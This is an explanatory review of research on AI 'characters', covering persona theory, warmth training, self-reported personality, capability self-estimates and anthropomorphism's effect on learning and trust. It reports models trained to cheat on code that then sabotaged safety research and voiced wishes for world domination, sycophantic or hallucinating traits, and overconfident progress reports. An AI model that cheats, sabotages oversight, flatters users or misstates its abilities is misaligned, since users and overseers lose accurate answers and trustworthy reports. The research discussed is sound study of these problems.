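Wichers and colleagues, and separately Tan and colleagues, prevented the model from becoming broadly harmful by keeping the undesirable replies but changing the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code. In the invented example, the helper and the saboteur might both write insecure code 90 percent of the time when asked to, so the probability of a saboteur would stay at 2 percent. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

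The second result is better evidence for the theory than the first. The code was essentially the same in both conditions, so if only the code mattered, the outcomes should have been the same. Marks and colleagues report a similar pair of results from Anthropic. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but this wider effect disappeared when Claude was asked during training to cheat.

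They were explaining results that were already known, which is also a weakness of Goedecke's argument about the Hugging Face agents. However, they credit the general idea to writers going back to 2022, and it can be used to make new predictions. Before training a model on an odd habit, a researcher can write down what sort of person has that habit and what else such a person would do.

Such predictions are more useful to developers than to users, because developers can see the training examples. The experiments measured how harmful the models' behaviour became, so they do not show whether someone could use a model's character to predict which questions it will get right.

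### Character traits inside the network

If a model represents characters internally, researchers should be able to find their traits in its activity. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) did this with two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to hallucinate.

Given a trait's name and a short description, an automated procedure writes prompts that draw out opposite kinds of reply, such as evil and non-evil. It then records the network's internal activity for each kind. The difference between the two patterns of activity is the persona vector for that trait.

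The team then added a vector to the model's activity while it was writing. With the "evil" vector the model began to talk about unethical acts, and with the "hallucination" vector it began to make things up, which showed that the vectors influence behaviour. The vectors were also active before the model began to reply, so the researchers could use them to predict the kind of reply. They could also predict the effects of training. When they trained a model on the real conversations that most strongly activated the sycophancy vector, it became more sycophantic than a model trained on a random selection.

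One result is harder to explain by thinking of the model as a human-like character. Anthropic reports that training models on mathematics questions with wrong answers made them more evil, more sycophantic and more inclined to hallucinate. A person who gets sums wrong may just be bad at mathematics, so explaining the result by character requires assuming that the model treated the wrong answers as deliberate. That may be true, but few people would have predicted it just from thinking about human beings.

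The tendency to hallucinate is the trait closest to capability, and a developer could monitor its vector for signs of an invented answer. Users of an ordinary chatbot can't see this internal activity, and the assistant's manner may stay the same when it invents something. The character also isn't always stable. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which emotional conversations could move a model away from its usual Assistant character.

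### Mistakes that people would not make

Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that seems to count against their theory. Models with advanced mathematical abilities have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and given bizarre answers to slightly altered versions of well-known riddles. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its working but began its answer by stating that the sum was incorrect, then apologised and confirmed that it was right. Marks and colleagues put this down to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. Newer models may well get these questions right.

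To reconcile such mistakes with their theory, Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. Or the number might have nothing to do with the character, for example if the author is using digits to send coded messages. Only this last explanation would count against the theory. Marks and colleagues think that when an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the underlying large language model (LLM), like the ignorant author, probably doesn't have the right answer. They conclude that the theory predicts human-like intentions, but that the assistant's ability to carry them out is "bounded by the LLM's actual capabilities".

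This is a reasonable defence, but it leaves the same gap between intention and ability as Dennett's approach. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since its supporters can attribute human-like behaviour to the character and everything else to the model.

A character's apparent mood sometimes predicts how well the model performs. Marks and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that it seemed to reason and make decisions less well when it did. A spectator who interpreted the panic as they would a person's would have been right to expect a bad move. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model playing one game, but researchers could look for the same pattern in other tasks.

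### Whether the character explains everything

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character accounts for. At one extreme, the model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them. People usually illustrate this view with a shoggoth, an alien monster, wearing a mask. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no goals of its own. There are also intermediate views. For example, training a model to keep users engaged might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention, even though none of the characters has that aim. If the shoggoth view is right, a person could understand the character perfectly and still be badly surprised by what the model does.

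In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, written as if by a user, that set one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. The task was a harmless calculation about dice if the coin landed heads, and a program to work out how to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result of the flip, and the model continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. It favored "heads" across 50 versions of the test, while the pre-trained model behind it typically gave the two results about equal probability.

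The missing word belonged to the user, so a preference confined to the Assistant should not have affected it. This effect is evidence against the idea that post-trained models are still pure text predictors. But the experiment does not show whether the model itself acquired the Assistant's preferences or the Assistant's traits carried over to other characters.

The theory may also become less accurate, because more intensive post-training could produce behaviour that depends less on the characters learned in pre-training. Developers expanded post-training substantially during 2025. Marks and colleagues have not found the theory less reliable since then, though they present this as an intuition and not a measurement.

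Anthropic's researchers are also describing their employer's product. The company trains Claude to respond warmly and have a good character, so it has an interest in people accepting that character as the right way to understand the system. Its staff can examine Claude in ways outsiders cannot, which makes their evidence valuable but difficult to check. Some of the supporting evidence comes from other companies' models. For example, Wang and colleagues found a feature inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

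### How training for warmth affects accuracy

The experiments so far provide little evidence about how a particular character affects the number of wrong answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, measured the effect of warmth. They collected 1,617 real conversations between people and language models and rewrote the models' replies to sound warmer without changing the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o.

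The researchers compared each warm model with its original on four sets of questions with checkable answers. They used 500 questions from each set except Disinfo, which has only 125. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grades against human grades.

| Question set | What it tests | Average rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical reasoning | 8.6 |
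| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Resistance to conspiracy theories | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA | General factual knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent across the tasks. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between tasks and models, warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, although none of the four task averages reaches 10. Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), which announced the version that Nature published in April 2026, gives the increase as 10 to 30 percent, which is a different quantity. If a model is wrong 20 percent of the time, a 30 percent increase brings its error rate to 26 percent, while a 30-point increase brings it to 50 percent. The 7.43-point average better summarizes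 the effect on plain questions, and Khaleej Times' *Friendly AI chatbots more prone to errors, new study finds* (2026) gives the same figure for the published study.

The gap in error rates between warm and original models grew when the researchers made the questions more personal. When the user's message expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points higher on the same questions without personal context. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. In one of the Oxford Internet Institute's examples, the original model confirmed that the Apollo moon landings were real, while the warm version said there were "lots of differing opinions".

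Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether the training had damaged the models' general abilities. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the condition. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, also increased errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

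Someone who thought of the assistant as a person would predict much of this, because kind people often soften the truth, especially for someone who is sad. The persona selection model could also explain why a change of style affected the content, since the sort of person who talks this way may also be reluctant to contradict anyone. The errors on plain trivia questions are harder to explain this way, because a person can be kind and still answer them correctly.

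A warm manner is therefore a weak sign that an assistant is less accurate, though a trusting user might assume the opposite. Error rates differed by as much as 31 percentage points between tasks, about four times the average effect of warmth, so the subject of a question predicts the risk of error better than the assistant's tone does. The researchers also made these models themselves, and a company that trained for warmth and accuracy together might avoid some of the loss in accuracy.

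### What chatbots report about themselves

Researchers have also asked chatbots to describe their own characters. In November 2026, Scientific Reports published an experiment by Körner and colleagues on recognising chatbots' writing. The team gave personality questionnaires to the same 70 people and seven chatbots. Nautilus reports that, on average, the chatbots described themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than the people did.

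These self-descriptions were fairly consistent. Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟*, an Arabic account of the study, reports that scores on the five main personality traits correlated at 0.88 with scores from a day later. The researchers considered this comparable to the usual figures for people. But Nautilus reports that only one chatbot repeated the questions after a day, so the figure may not hold for the other six. Mediafax's *Ce personalitate cred că au chatboții AI?*, a Romanian report, says the researchers tested each model ten times and found relatively constant profiles.

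The profiles may also depend on the language someone uses. Digital Trends' *New study finds chatbots exhibit different personality traits across languages* describes research in which five chatbots answered a 60-statement questionnaire 30 times in each language. Their answers were generally stable within a language but shifted between languages, though some shifts were tiny. For example, ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 for open-mindedness in English and 4.81 in Mandarin on a five-point scale.

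Even if a model described itself with perfect consistency, the description might be false or unrelated to its ability. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, researchers gave a similar questionnaire 20 times to each of three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27 for agreeableness on a five-point scale, even though GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-3.5. For conscientiousness they scored 4.06, 4.12 and 4.69, compared with a human average of 3.55. GPT-5's higher score is weak evidence that it does better work, because GPT-3.5 already rated itself well above the average person, and GPT-4o, a much more capable model, scored only 0.06 higher than GPT-3.5.

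Traits can affect behaviour when researchers change them. *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study of three models in which agreeableness was the main trait that promoted cooperation, while the other traits had little effect. But a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what a model does. Serapio-García, a researcher quoted in St John's College, Cambridge's *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, warns that a chatbot can call itself very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks.

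### Asking an assistant whether it can do a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether you can find out if a language model can do a task by asking it, as a manager might ask a colleague. They asked models for their probability of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks and, separately, had them attempt the tasks. All the models were overconfident, predicting more successes than they achieved.

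The researchers also measured how well the estimates separated the tasks a model could do from those it couldn't. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen task the model solved received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Most models did better than chance, but newer and larger ones generally did no better than others, except in the Claude family, where the more capable models tended to have better estimates.

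Overconfidence and poor separation have different consequences for users. Suppose the assistant in the earlier worked example estimated a 90 percent chance of success on every type A question and 80 percent on every type B question. It would predict 170 right answers out of 200 and give 130, so it would be overconfident by 20 points. Its separation score would be about 0.77. Yet a user who noticed the pattern could accept only the answers with a 90 percent estimate, which would mean accepting every type A answer and no type B answer, the best rule in the table. If the assistant estimated 65 percent for every question, it would not be overconfident, but its estimates would be useless for choosing between answers.

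In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine paid tasks. A model could decline a task or accept it, gaining a dollar if it succeeded and losing a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them, and they told it the result after each attempt. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and made almost nothing. In general, the models that improved did so mainly by becoming more cautious, and they got little better at telling which tasks they could do.

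A third experiment used longer software problems, and the models gave a new estimate after each step. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with a problem. Instead, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. An assistant's progress report halfway through a job may therefore be less trustworthy than its estimate at the start.

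People are often bad at predicting their own performance too. In work cited by Barkan and colleagues, Cash and colleagues used trivia and hand-drawn pictures and found that models' predictions were typically about as accurate as people's, or better. So overconfidence does not by itself make an assistant unlike a person. But people who have worked with a colleague for years have usually learned how much to discount that colleague's promises, and a new user has no such experience with an assistant.

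More recent models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of completing tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal. On the easier set of tasks, the average prediction was 13 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2, 22 points for Tmax-9B and 38 points for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All the models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell, so their estimates were less accurate on the tasks where users would most need a warning.

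## Learning experiments: what people take from characters and stories

Even if an assistant's character matched its behaviour perfectly, users would benefit only if they learned the right things from it. Experiments on learning can test this, but most are not about AI and apply to it only by analogy. In these, researchers have compared stories with essays, picture books about human-like animals with realistic ones, and lessons with and without a cartoon teacher. In a few studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers taught people about AI itself, but they mostly measured something other than knowledge of what a system can do.

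### Stories compared with essays

The claim that a character makes a complex system easy to understand draws on a common belief that people learn better from stories. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 37 articles that tested this belief, with 150 comparisons and 33,078 people in total. In each experiment, people read or heard stories, essays or both, and the same kind of memory or comprehension test was used for both types of text.

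On average, people remembered and understood the stories better than the essays, by 0.55 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.79). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average story reader would have done better than about 71 percent of the essay readers.

The results varied widely. Mar and colleagues estimate that 98 percent of the variation reflected real differences between the comparisons rather than chance. In one experiment, readers scored 78 percent on a story and 45 percent on an essay, while in another they scored 64 percent on the story and 76 percent on the essay. Mar and colleagues checked seven possible reasons, such as the readers' age and the difficulty of the texts, but none had a statistically significant effect.

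The comparisons most relevant to deciding how to explain AI are the 42, out of 150, that tried to give the story and the essay similar content. Their average was almost the same, at 0.57, but the confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 1.27, so the true advantage could be large or zero. It is also uncertain whether the advantage lasts, because only four articles tested people after a delay.

In *Learning and memory of factual content from narrative and expository text*, Wolfe and Mienko taught 90 undergraduates about the circulatory system through either a story or an essay. The experiment is one of the closest parallels to explaining a technical system. In scores compiled by Mar and colleagues, story readers remembered slightly more (34 percent against 31 in one comparison and 34 against 30 in another), while essay readers did slightly better on comprehension (20 percent against 17 and 18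 against 17). These differences are much smaller than the overall average would suggest.

The average may also be too high. Less precise studies tended to find larger advantages for stories, which could mean that researchers had trouble publishing results that favored essays. Mar and colleagues found this pattern for memory but not for comprehension, where the average advantage was 0.48. In the two unpublished studies they obtained, essay readers scored higher in all six comparisons. This is consistent with publication bias, but two studies aren't enough to establish it, particularly since the same researcher worked on both.

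Mar and colleagues suggest several reasons why stories might be easier. One is that stories resemble everyday life, so readers can fill in what the author leaves out. If a character's friends hold a party without inviting her, readers know she will be hurt without being told. But readers of a popular story about AI characters, such as Patel's essay on the Hugging Face agents, could be misled if they fill the gaps with what people would have done.

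A comprehension test would not catch this mistake, because it measures how well readers understood what the text said or implied. Readers could get full marks on a story that gave them a false picture of the real system. Mar and colleagues themselves warn against forcing all information into narrative form.

### Picture books about talking animals

In *Do cavies talk?*, Ganea, Canfield and colleagues (2014) tested what children learned from picture books and what they wrongly believed afterwards. The researchers wrote books about three animals that few children know: cavies (relatives of the guinea pig), oxpeckers and handfish. Each book contained three facts about its animal, such as where it lives and what it eats. In the human-like versions, the animals also talked and had human feelings. For example, a mother cavy tucked her babies into bed and told them not to be afraid, because she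 would listen for noises with her big ears.

A researcher read each book to the child twice and then left the table. A second researcher came over with a photograph of the real animal, said that she knew nothing about it, and asked the child for help. She asked about facts from the book and about human traits, such as whether cavies talk, whether handfish can feel proud and whether oxpeckers have friends. She also asked about facts that were not in the book, to check how much the child already knew or could guess.

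In the first study, 70 children aged 3 to 5 in the Boston area saw realistic pictures of animals and heard either factual or human-like language. The type of language made no reliable difference to how many facts they learned, but the human-like language made them more likely to believe that real animals have human traits. Children who heard it accepted 63 percent of those traits, compared with 47 percent among those who heard the factual language.

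The second study, in Toronto, used pictures of animals in human situations, such as a bird wearing clothes and reading a book. These pictures seemed to do little harm when the language was factual, but when the researchers combined them with human-like language, children learned fewer facts and accepted more human traits as true of the animals. Ganea and colleagues also questioned 18 five-year-olds who had not read any of the books.

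The table shows the five-year-olds' scores converted to percentages. Each child answered six questions about facts in the books and six about human traits. The last column gives the average number of mistakes on all twelve.

| Book | Facts answered correctly | Human traits wrongly accepted | Mistakes out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No book | 68% | 50% | 4.9 |
| Factual language, realistic pictures | 98% | 37% | 2.3 |
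| Human-like language, realistic pictures | 94% | 60% | 4.0 |
| Factual language, human-like pictures | 93% | 44% | 3.1 |
| Human-like language and pictures | 89% | 71% | 4.9 |

A typical five-year-old who had not read a book got about four of the six facts about cavies right, through guessing and general knowledge, and wrongly accepted three of the six human traits. One who had read the fully human-like book got more than five facts right but accepted more than four traits, so the total number of mistakes was the same. The book had taught the child where cavies live and what they eat, but also that they talk or have human feelings, and a teacher who tested only the facts would miss these false beliefs.

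Children learned at least as many facts from the realistic book as from the human-like story, and made about half as many mistakes. So the story improved recall compared with no book, but not compared with a plain account of the same facts.

The groups were small, and the rows combine children from two cities. The difference in accepted traits between the fully human-like book and the realistic one was statistically significant. The difference between the human-like book and no book fell just short of the usual threshold, so it is less certain that the story made children's beliefs worse.

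The human-like books had described the animals doing the things covered by the trait questions, so a child who wrongly answered that cavies talk may have remembered the book accurately and then applied it to real cavies. Ganea and colleagues did not ask about other animals, and they say that future research should test whether children extend the belief to them. According to Ganea and colleagues, another experiment, *Humans (really) are animals*, found that five-year-olds who had read about human-like bears were less willing to assume that a biological property of one animal also belonged to others.

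Children in the Boston study rejected some human traits more readily than others, accepting 37 percent of physical behaviours such as talking but more than 60 percent of emotions and social abilities. *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information*, a review, suggests that human traits may be an especially hard kind of fantasy to recognise because they match children's own lives. Children cry when they are sad, so it seems plausible to them that animals do too.

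Adults are better than preschoolers at separating fiction from fact, so these effects may not be the same size in adults. But adults could have a similar difficulty with stories about AI. They might not question a story in which a chatbot double-checks its figures before answering, though few would believe one in which it falls in love.

### Cartoon teachers

For decades, educational software has used on-screen characters, which researchers call pedagogical agents. Since the 1990s, researchers have used the term "persona effect" for students' tendency to think better of a lesson when it includes a lifelike character. This tendency doesn't show whether those students also learn more.

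In *Using Physiological Measures to Assess the Effects of Animated Pedagogical Agents*, Romero-Hall, Watson and Papelis (2014) tracked students' eyes and recorded their facial expressions during a lesson, then tested them. Students who had an emotionally expressive character paid more visual attention to the lesson, and the character affected how sad and scared they appeared. But students who had no character got higher test scores.

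That result is not typical. *How Effective are Pedagogical Agents for Learning?* (2013) combined 43 studies with 3,088 participants and found a small positive effect on learning. *Effectiveness of multimedia pedagogical agents predicted by diverse theories* (2021) combined 32 comparisons involving 2,104 people and found an advantage of 0.20 standard deviations over lessons without a character. By the same conversion, the average student with a character would score higher than about 58 percent of those without one.

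Mayer and Fiorella (2021), in *Multimedia Learning with Animated Pedagogical Agents*, found a larger effect on students' ability to apply the material to new problems (0.45) than on their memory of it (0.23). *Affect in embodied pedagogical agents*, a review that combined 30 studies of characters that show emotion, found that using them correlated with motivation (0.35), remembering the material (0.29) and applying it (0.26). Emotional characters therefore seem to help both motivation and learning, but motivation somewhat more.

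Making the character more human does not clearly add to the benefit. In the 2021 analysis of 32 comparisons, flat drawings (effect size 0.38) tended to help more than three-dimensional figures (0.11). Neither a voice nor movement made a clear difference. Zhao, Mayer and colleagues showed college students a video lesson on chemical bonds, taught by either a human instructor or one of several animated characters. They found no significant differences in how much the students remembered or could apply.

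There is also little evidence that a character makes difficult material less mentally demanding. *The facts about the effects of pedagogical agents on learners’ cognitive load* combined 37 studies from 24 papers and found almost no average change in mental effort (−0.053 standard deviations). It suggests that the character's social support may help students process the lesson while its image competes for their attention, and that these two effects may cancel out.

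These experiments suggest that a character can help people learn a subject such as chemistry, but they don't show that people understand the character's own abilities. The students in Zhao and colleagues' study watched a recorded lesson, so they never had to judge whether the character might be wrong. Someone learning chemistry from an AI assistant has to make that judgment all the time, and could do well on a chemistry test without knowing which of the assistant's answers to check.

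### Stories that teach how AI works

The most direct test of a story about AI comes from Isabella Pu's MIT thesis, *Interactive Storybooks for Early AI Literacy* (2025). Pu created ten storybooks for children aged 6 to 9, with built-in games and AI tools. The hero, Doodlebot, is a friendly robot that must learn creative tasks with the child's help. The plot introduces the idea that people train AI models and puts the child in the role of designer.

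Pu first tried four of the books at a summer camp. The children were proud of what they made, but many called the story parts boring and said they preferred the games. She then ran a study in children's homes. Both groups had the same games and AI activities, but one had the full story and the other had only written instructions.

Both groups reported about the same level of enjoyment. The children who had the story learned significantly more, and their confidence and self-rated knowledge also rose more. They often referred to the story when they explained AI concepts. In Romero-Hall and colleagues' experiment, students who had the expressive character paid more attention to the lesson, but those without a character did better on the test. In Pu's experiment, children who had called the stories boring might well have been learning from them. Attention and enjoyment are therefore not reliable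 signs that a character helps people learn.

Pu's study is also the strongest evidence for personified explanations of AI, because the comparison group did the same activities without the story. But removing the story also removed most of the character, so the study can't show whether the story or the character helped. It measured knowledge of AI and robotics concepts, such as training, not whether participants knew which tasks a given system would get wrong.

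Doodlebot has one advantage over the talking cavy, because its main human trait matches something true of real models. It cannot do a task until someone has taught it, and a model's abilities also depend heavily on its training. Children might still take the comparison too far, for example by expecting a model to learn from a single correction as a pupil might. To find out, researchers would have to ask children about human traits that models lack as well as facts about models, as Ganea and colleagues did with animals.

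Adults can learn about an AI system from a story without any character in it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes experiments by Martens and colleagues, who used language models to turn technical explanations of AI predictions into short narratives. One kind of technical explanation, SHAP, scores each input by how much it contributed to the prediction. General users found the narrative more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93 percent of cases. The narratives also tended to greatly improve users' objective understanding of the model's reasoning, but they did not affect whether users agreed with its decisions.

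This study concerns AI and measures knowledge, but its comparison favours the stories because raw SHAP output is a set of numbers that most people find hard to interpret. An ordinary paragraph explaining the numbers might have worked as well as a narrative. The participants learned why a model had made particular predictions. That could help someone spot a bad reason, such as a loan decision that depended on an irrelevant detail, but it would not tell them how often the model was right.

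So far, comics about AI have been backed more by arguments than by evidence. DaSCI's *KAI AND WAT* (2025) introduces a Spanish research institute's comic series for young people, teachers and the general public. Kai's companion, WAT, is a personal assistant and health carer. Huertas Rosales calls WAT "a constant, intelligent, connected presence" and says the project chose a comic because comics make complex topics accessible by combining emotion with thought. The comic might get a teenager interested in AI, but a reader could also conclude that an assistant's constant presence means its health advice is always right.

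Children may have such ideas before a study begins. *Tinker Tales* (2026) describes a system that lets children make up stories with an AI. In a questionnaire they answered before using it, many of the children described AI as a friend or a robot. Sixty percent recognised that a talking phone uses AI, but only 30 percent said the same of recommendation systems. Half thought that AI creates stories by itself, and 20 percent thought that it learns from books. Because the children had not yet used the system, their answers cannot show whether a talking character made their beliefs more or less accurate.

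A study of 10- to 16-year-olds has a more worrying example in its title, *If we are good friends, AI doesn't spy so much*. The researchers surveyed 71 young people and held focus groups with 36 to find out what they understood about using AI safely, but did not test a lesson or compare ways of presenting AI. The title still shows how a reasonable expectation about people can be false when applied to software. A friend may keep a secret out of loyalty, but a company's policies and systems determine what it does with a conversation, however friendly the chatbot is.

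### A personified account against a plain one

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on adults that comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers made three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how a model generates text, the tool video explained what people can use it for, and the companion video described it as a potential social partner with intentions. These correspond to Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. To keep the videos otherwise similar, the researchers used the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and short explanation of how models learn from data.

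In a November 2024 experiment, 470 American adults without expertise in AI were randomly assigned to watch a video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. They then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos influenced participants' trust in the models and general feelings about them, but not beliefs about their mental capacities.

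Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and got the same result for mental capacities. They also had participants use a model's responses to look up factual information. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory responses. A plain explanation of how the system works may help people notice at least one kind of bad answer.

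Chen and colleagues found that a few minutes of personification can change what adults believe about AI, much as the human-like books changed what children believed about cavies. However, the mental-capacity ratings are harder to score than Ganea and colleagues' questions. A child who says that cavies talk is wrong, but it is less clear how far a language model can "remember things". We therefore cannot tell from the higher ratings how many mistakes the companion video caused, or whether people knew which tasks a model could do.

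No controlled study appears to have given people either a personified or a plain account of the same AI system and then tested their knowledge of its abilities, but existing studies offer methods and materials for one. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared interactive and static tutorials on AI, without a story or a character, and asked participants about scenarios on the topic they had studied and on topics they had not. A similar study could use Chen and colleagues' matched videos to describe one real assistant, including some of its strengths and weaknesses. Participants would then predict how well it would do on tasks mentioned in the video and on new ones, and the researchers would compare these predictions with the assistant's actual results.

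## Trust experiments: the effect of human-like cues

Long before today's chatbots, researchers tested whether a name and a voice make people trust a machine. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put people in a driving simulator with an ordinary car, a car that controlled its own steering and speed, or a similar self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. People trusted the car with the voice most, according to questionnaires, their behaviour and physiological measurements.

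The voice gave people no information about how well the car drove, so the extra trust was what Jacovi and colleagues call unwarranted, meaning that the car's ability did not cause it. But people did not necessarily trust the car too much. Someone who had been too nervous about a safe car would have ended up closer to calibrated trust, while someone who already trusted it enough would have come to trust it too much. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare people's trust with how well the system performs, which few of the later chatbot experiments did.

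### Which cues make a chatbot seem human

Designers often combine several human-like cues, but some matter much more than others. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) tested three cues in all eight combinations. In the experiment, 1,256 adults, more than 90 percent of them American, asked an AI financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had either a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, and either the name "David" or a code such as "bot#156". It wrote either in a friendly style with small talk or in a distant, procedural one.

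Participants then rated how human-like the adviser seemed on a seven-point scale. The friendly style raised the rating by 0.29 points, and the photo raised it by 0.20, a borderline statistically significant effect. The name raised it by less than 0.01. An adviser with all three cues scored 0.57 points (0.35 standard deviations) higher than one with none. But the differences between the eight versions accounted for only 1.6 percent of the variation in the ratings, so people who saw the same adviser often had very different impressions of it.

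The word "I" also seems to matter less than critics of human-like design might expect. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, showed 1,530 American adults a simulated language model that answered either in text alone or in text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "The system". Adding speech made the model seem more human-like and its answers seem more accurate, but using "I" had no overall effect.

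In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. They then asked participants to describe anything that had made the chatbot seem human or not human. About 32 percent mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24 percent how well the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23 percent how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned warmth.

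People may not notice everything that influences them, though. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that raising a chatbot's warmth from minimal to maximal increased its average human-likeness rating by 1.31 points on a seven-point scale, more than twice the combined effect of Reani and colleagues' photo, name and friendly style.

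In all these experiments, how the system communicates matters more than its name. If a company replaced its assistant's name with a code but kept the chatty style, the assistant would probably seem about as human as before.

### Seeming human and seeming reliable

A chatbot can seem more human without seeming more trustworthy, as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues showed in a second experiment with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They tested two ways of making GPT-4o more human-like. The first was a more human design, with a name such as Alex, a human emoji, an informal tone and a varying response speed. The second was a warmer conversation, in which GPT-4o was instructed to be warm and empathetic, ask social follow-up questions and adapt to the user's style. On a five-point scale, the design raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 points, the warmer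 conversation by 0.18, and the two together by 0.39.

The researchers measured trust with a game that had a real incentive, in which participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. In the standard version of this trust game, the points sent are multiplied and the recipient decides how many to return, so senders gain only if they get back more than they sent. People who had talked to the most human-like version entrusted almost exactly as many points as those who had talked to the least human-like one, a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. The human-like versions also did not significantly raise the trust that participants reported.

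Human-like cues made people write more, by 0.25 standard deviations. Part of the increase may have occurred because the human-like chatbots also wrote more, which encouraged longer replies. In the first experiment, 76 percent of people said they would prefer a chatbot even more human-like than the one they had just used. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to add human-like cues even if the cues don't raise trust.

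Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because people's opinion of the chatbot's competence also stayed the same. The experiment took place at Google Research. Google sells chatbots, so it benefits from the finding that human-like design does not automatically lead to excessive trust. However, the researchers set their rules for excluding participants in advance and released the conversations, so outsiders can check much of the work.

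The trust game measures behaviour, but that behaviour mainly reflects whether people expect the chatbot to share fairly, not whether they rely on its answers. This expectation is closer to what Everett and colleagues call moral trust. Someone might entrust no points to a chatbot and still accept its explanation of a tax rule. The game therefore cannot show whether people accept more wrong answers from a human-like system.

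Reani and colleagues measured only reported trust, and they also found no significant differences between their eight versions of the adviser. They asked about cognitive trust, the belief that the adviser is competent and reliable, and affective trust, the feeling that it is warm and means well. But people who saw the adviser as more human-like reported more of both, whichever version they had used, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust.

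Reani and colleagues take this to mean that cues affect trust indirectly, by making the adviser seem more human. If so, the effect would be small. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness was associated with 0.218 more points of cognitive trust, so the 0.57 points gained from all three cues would add about 0.12. With about 157 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of that size. But the correlation may have other causes. People who like AI in general may have rated the adviser highly on everything, and participants answered all the questions in one sitting after the conversation.

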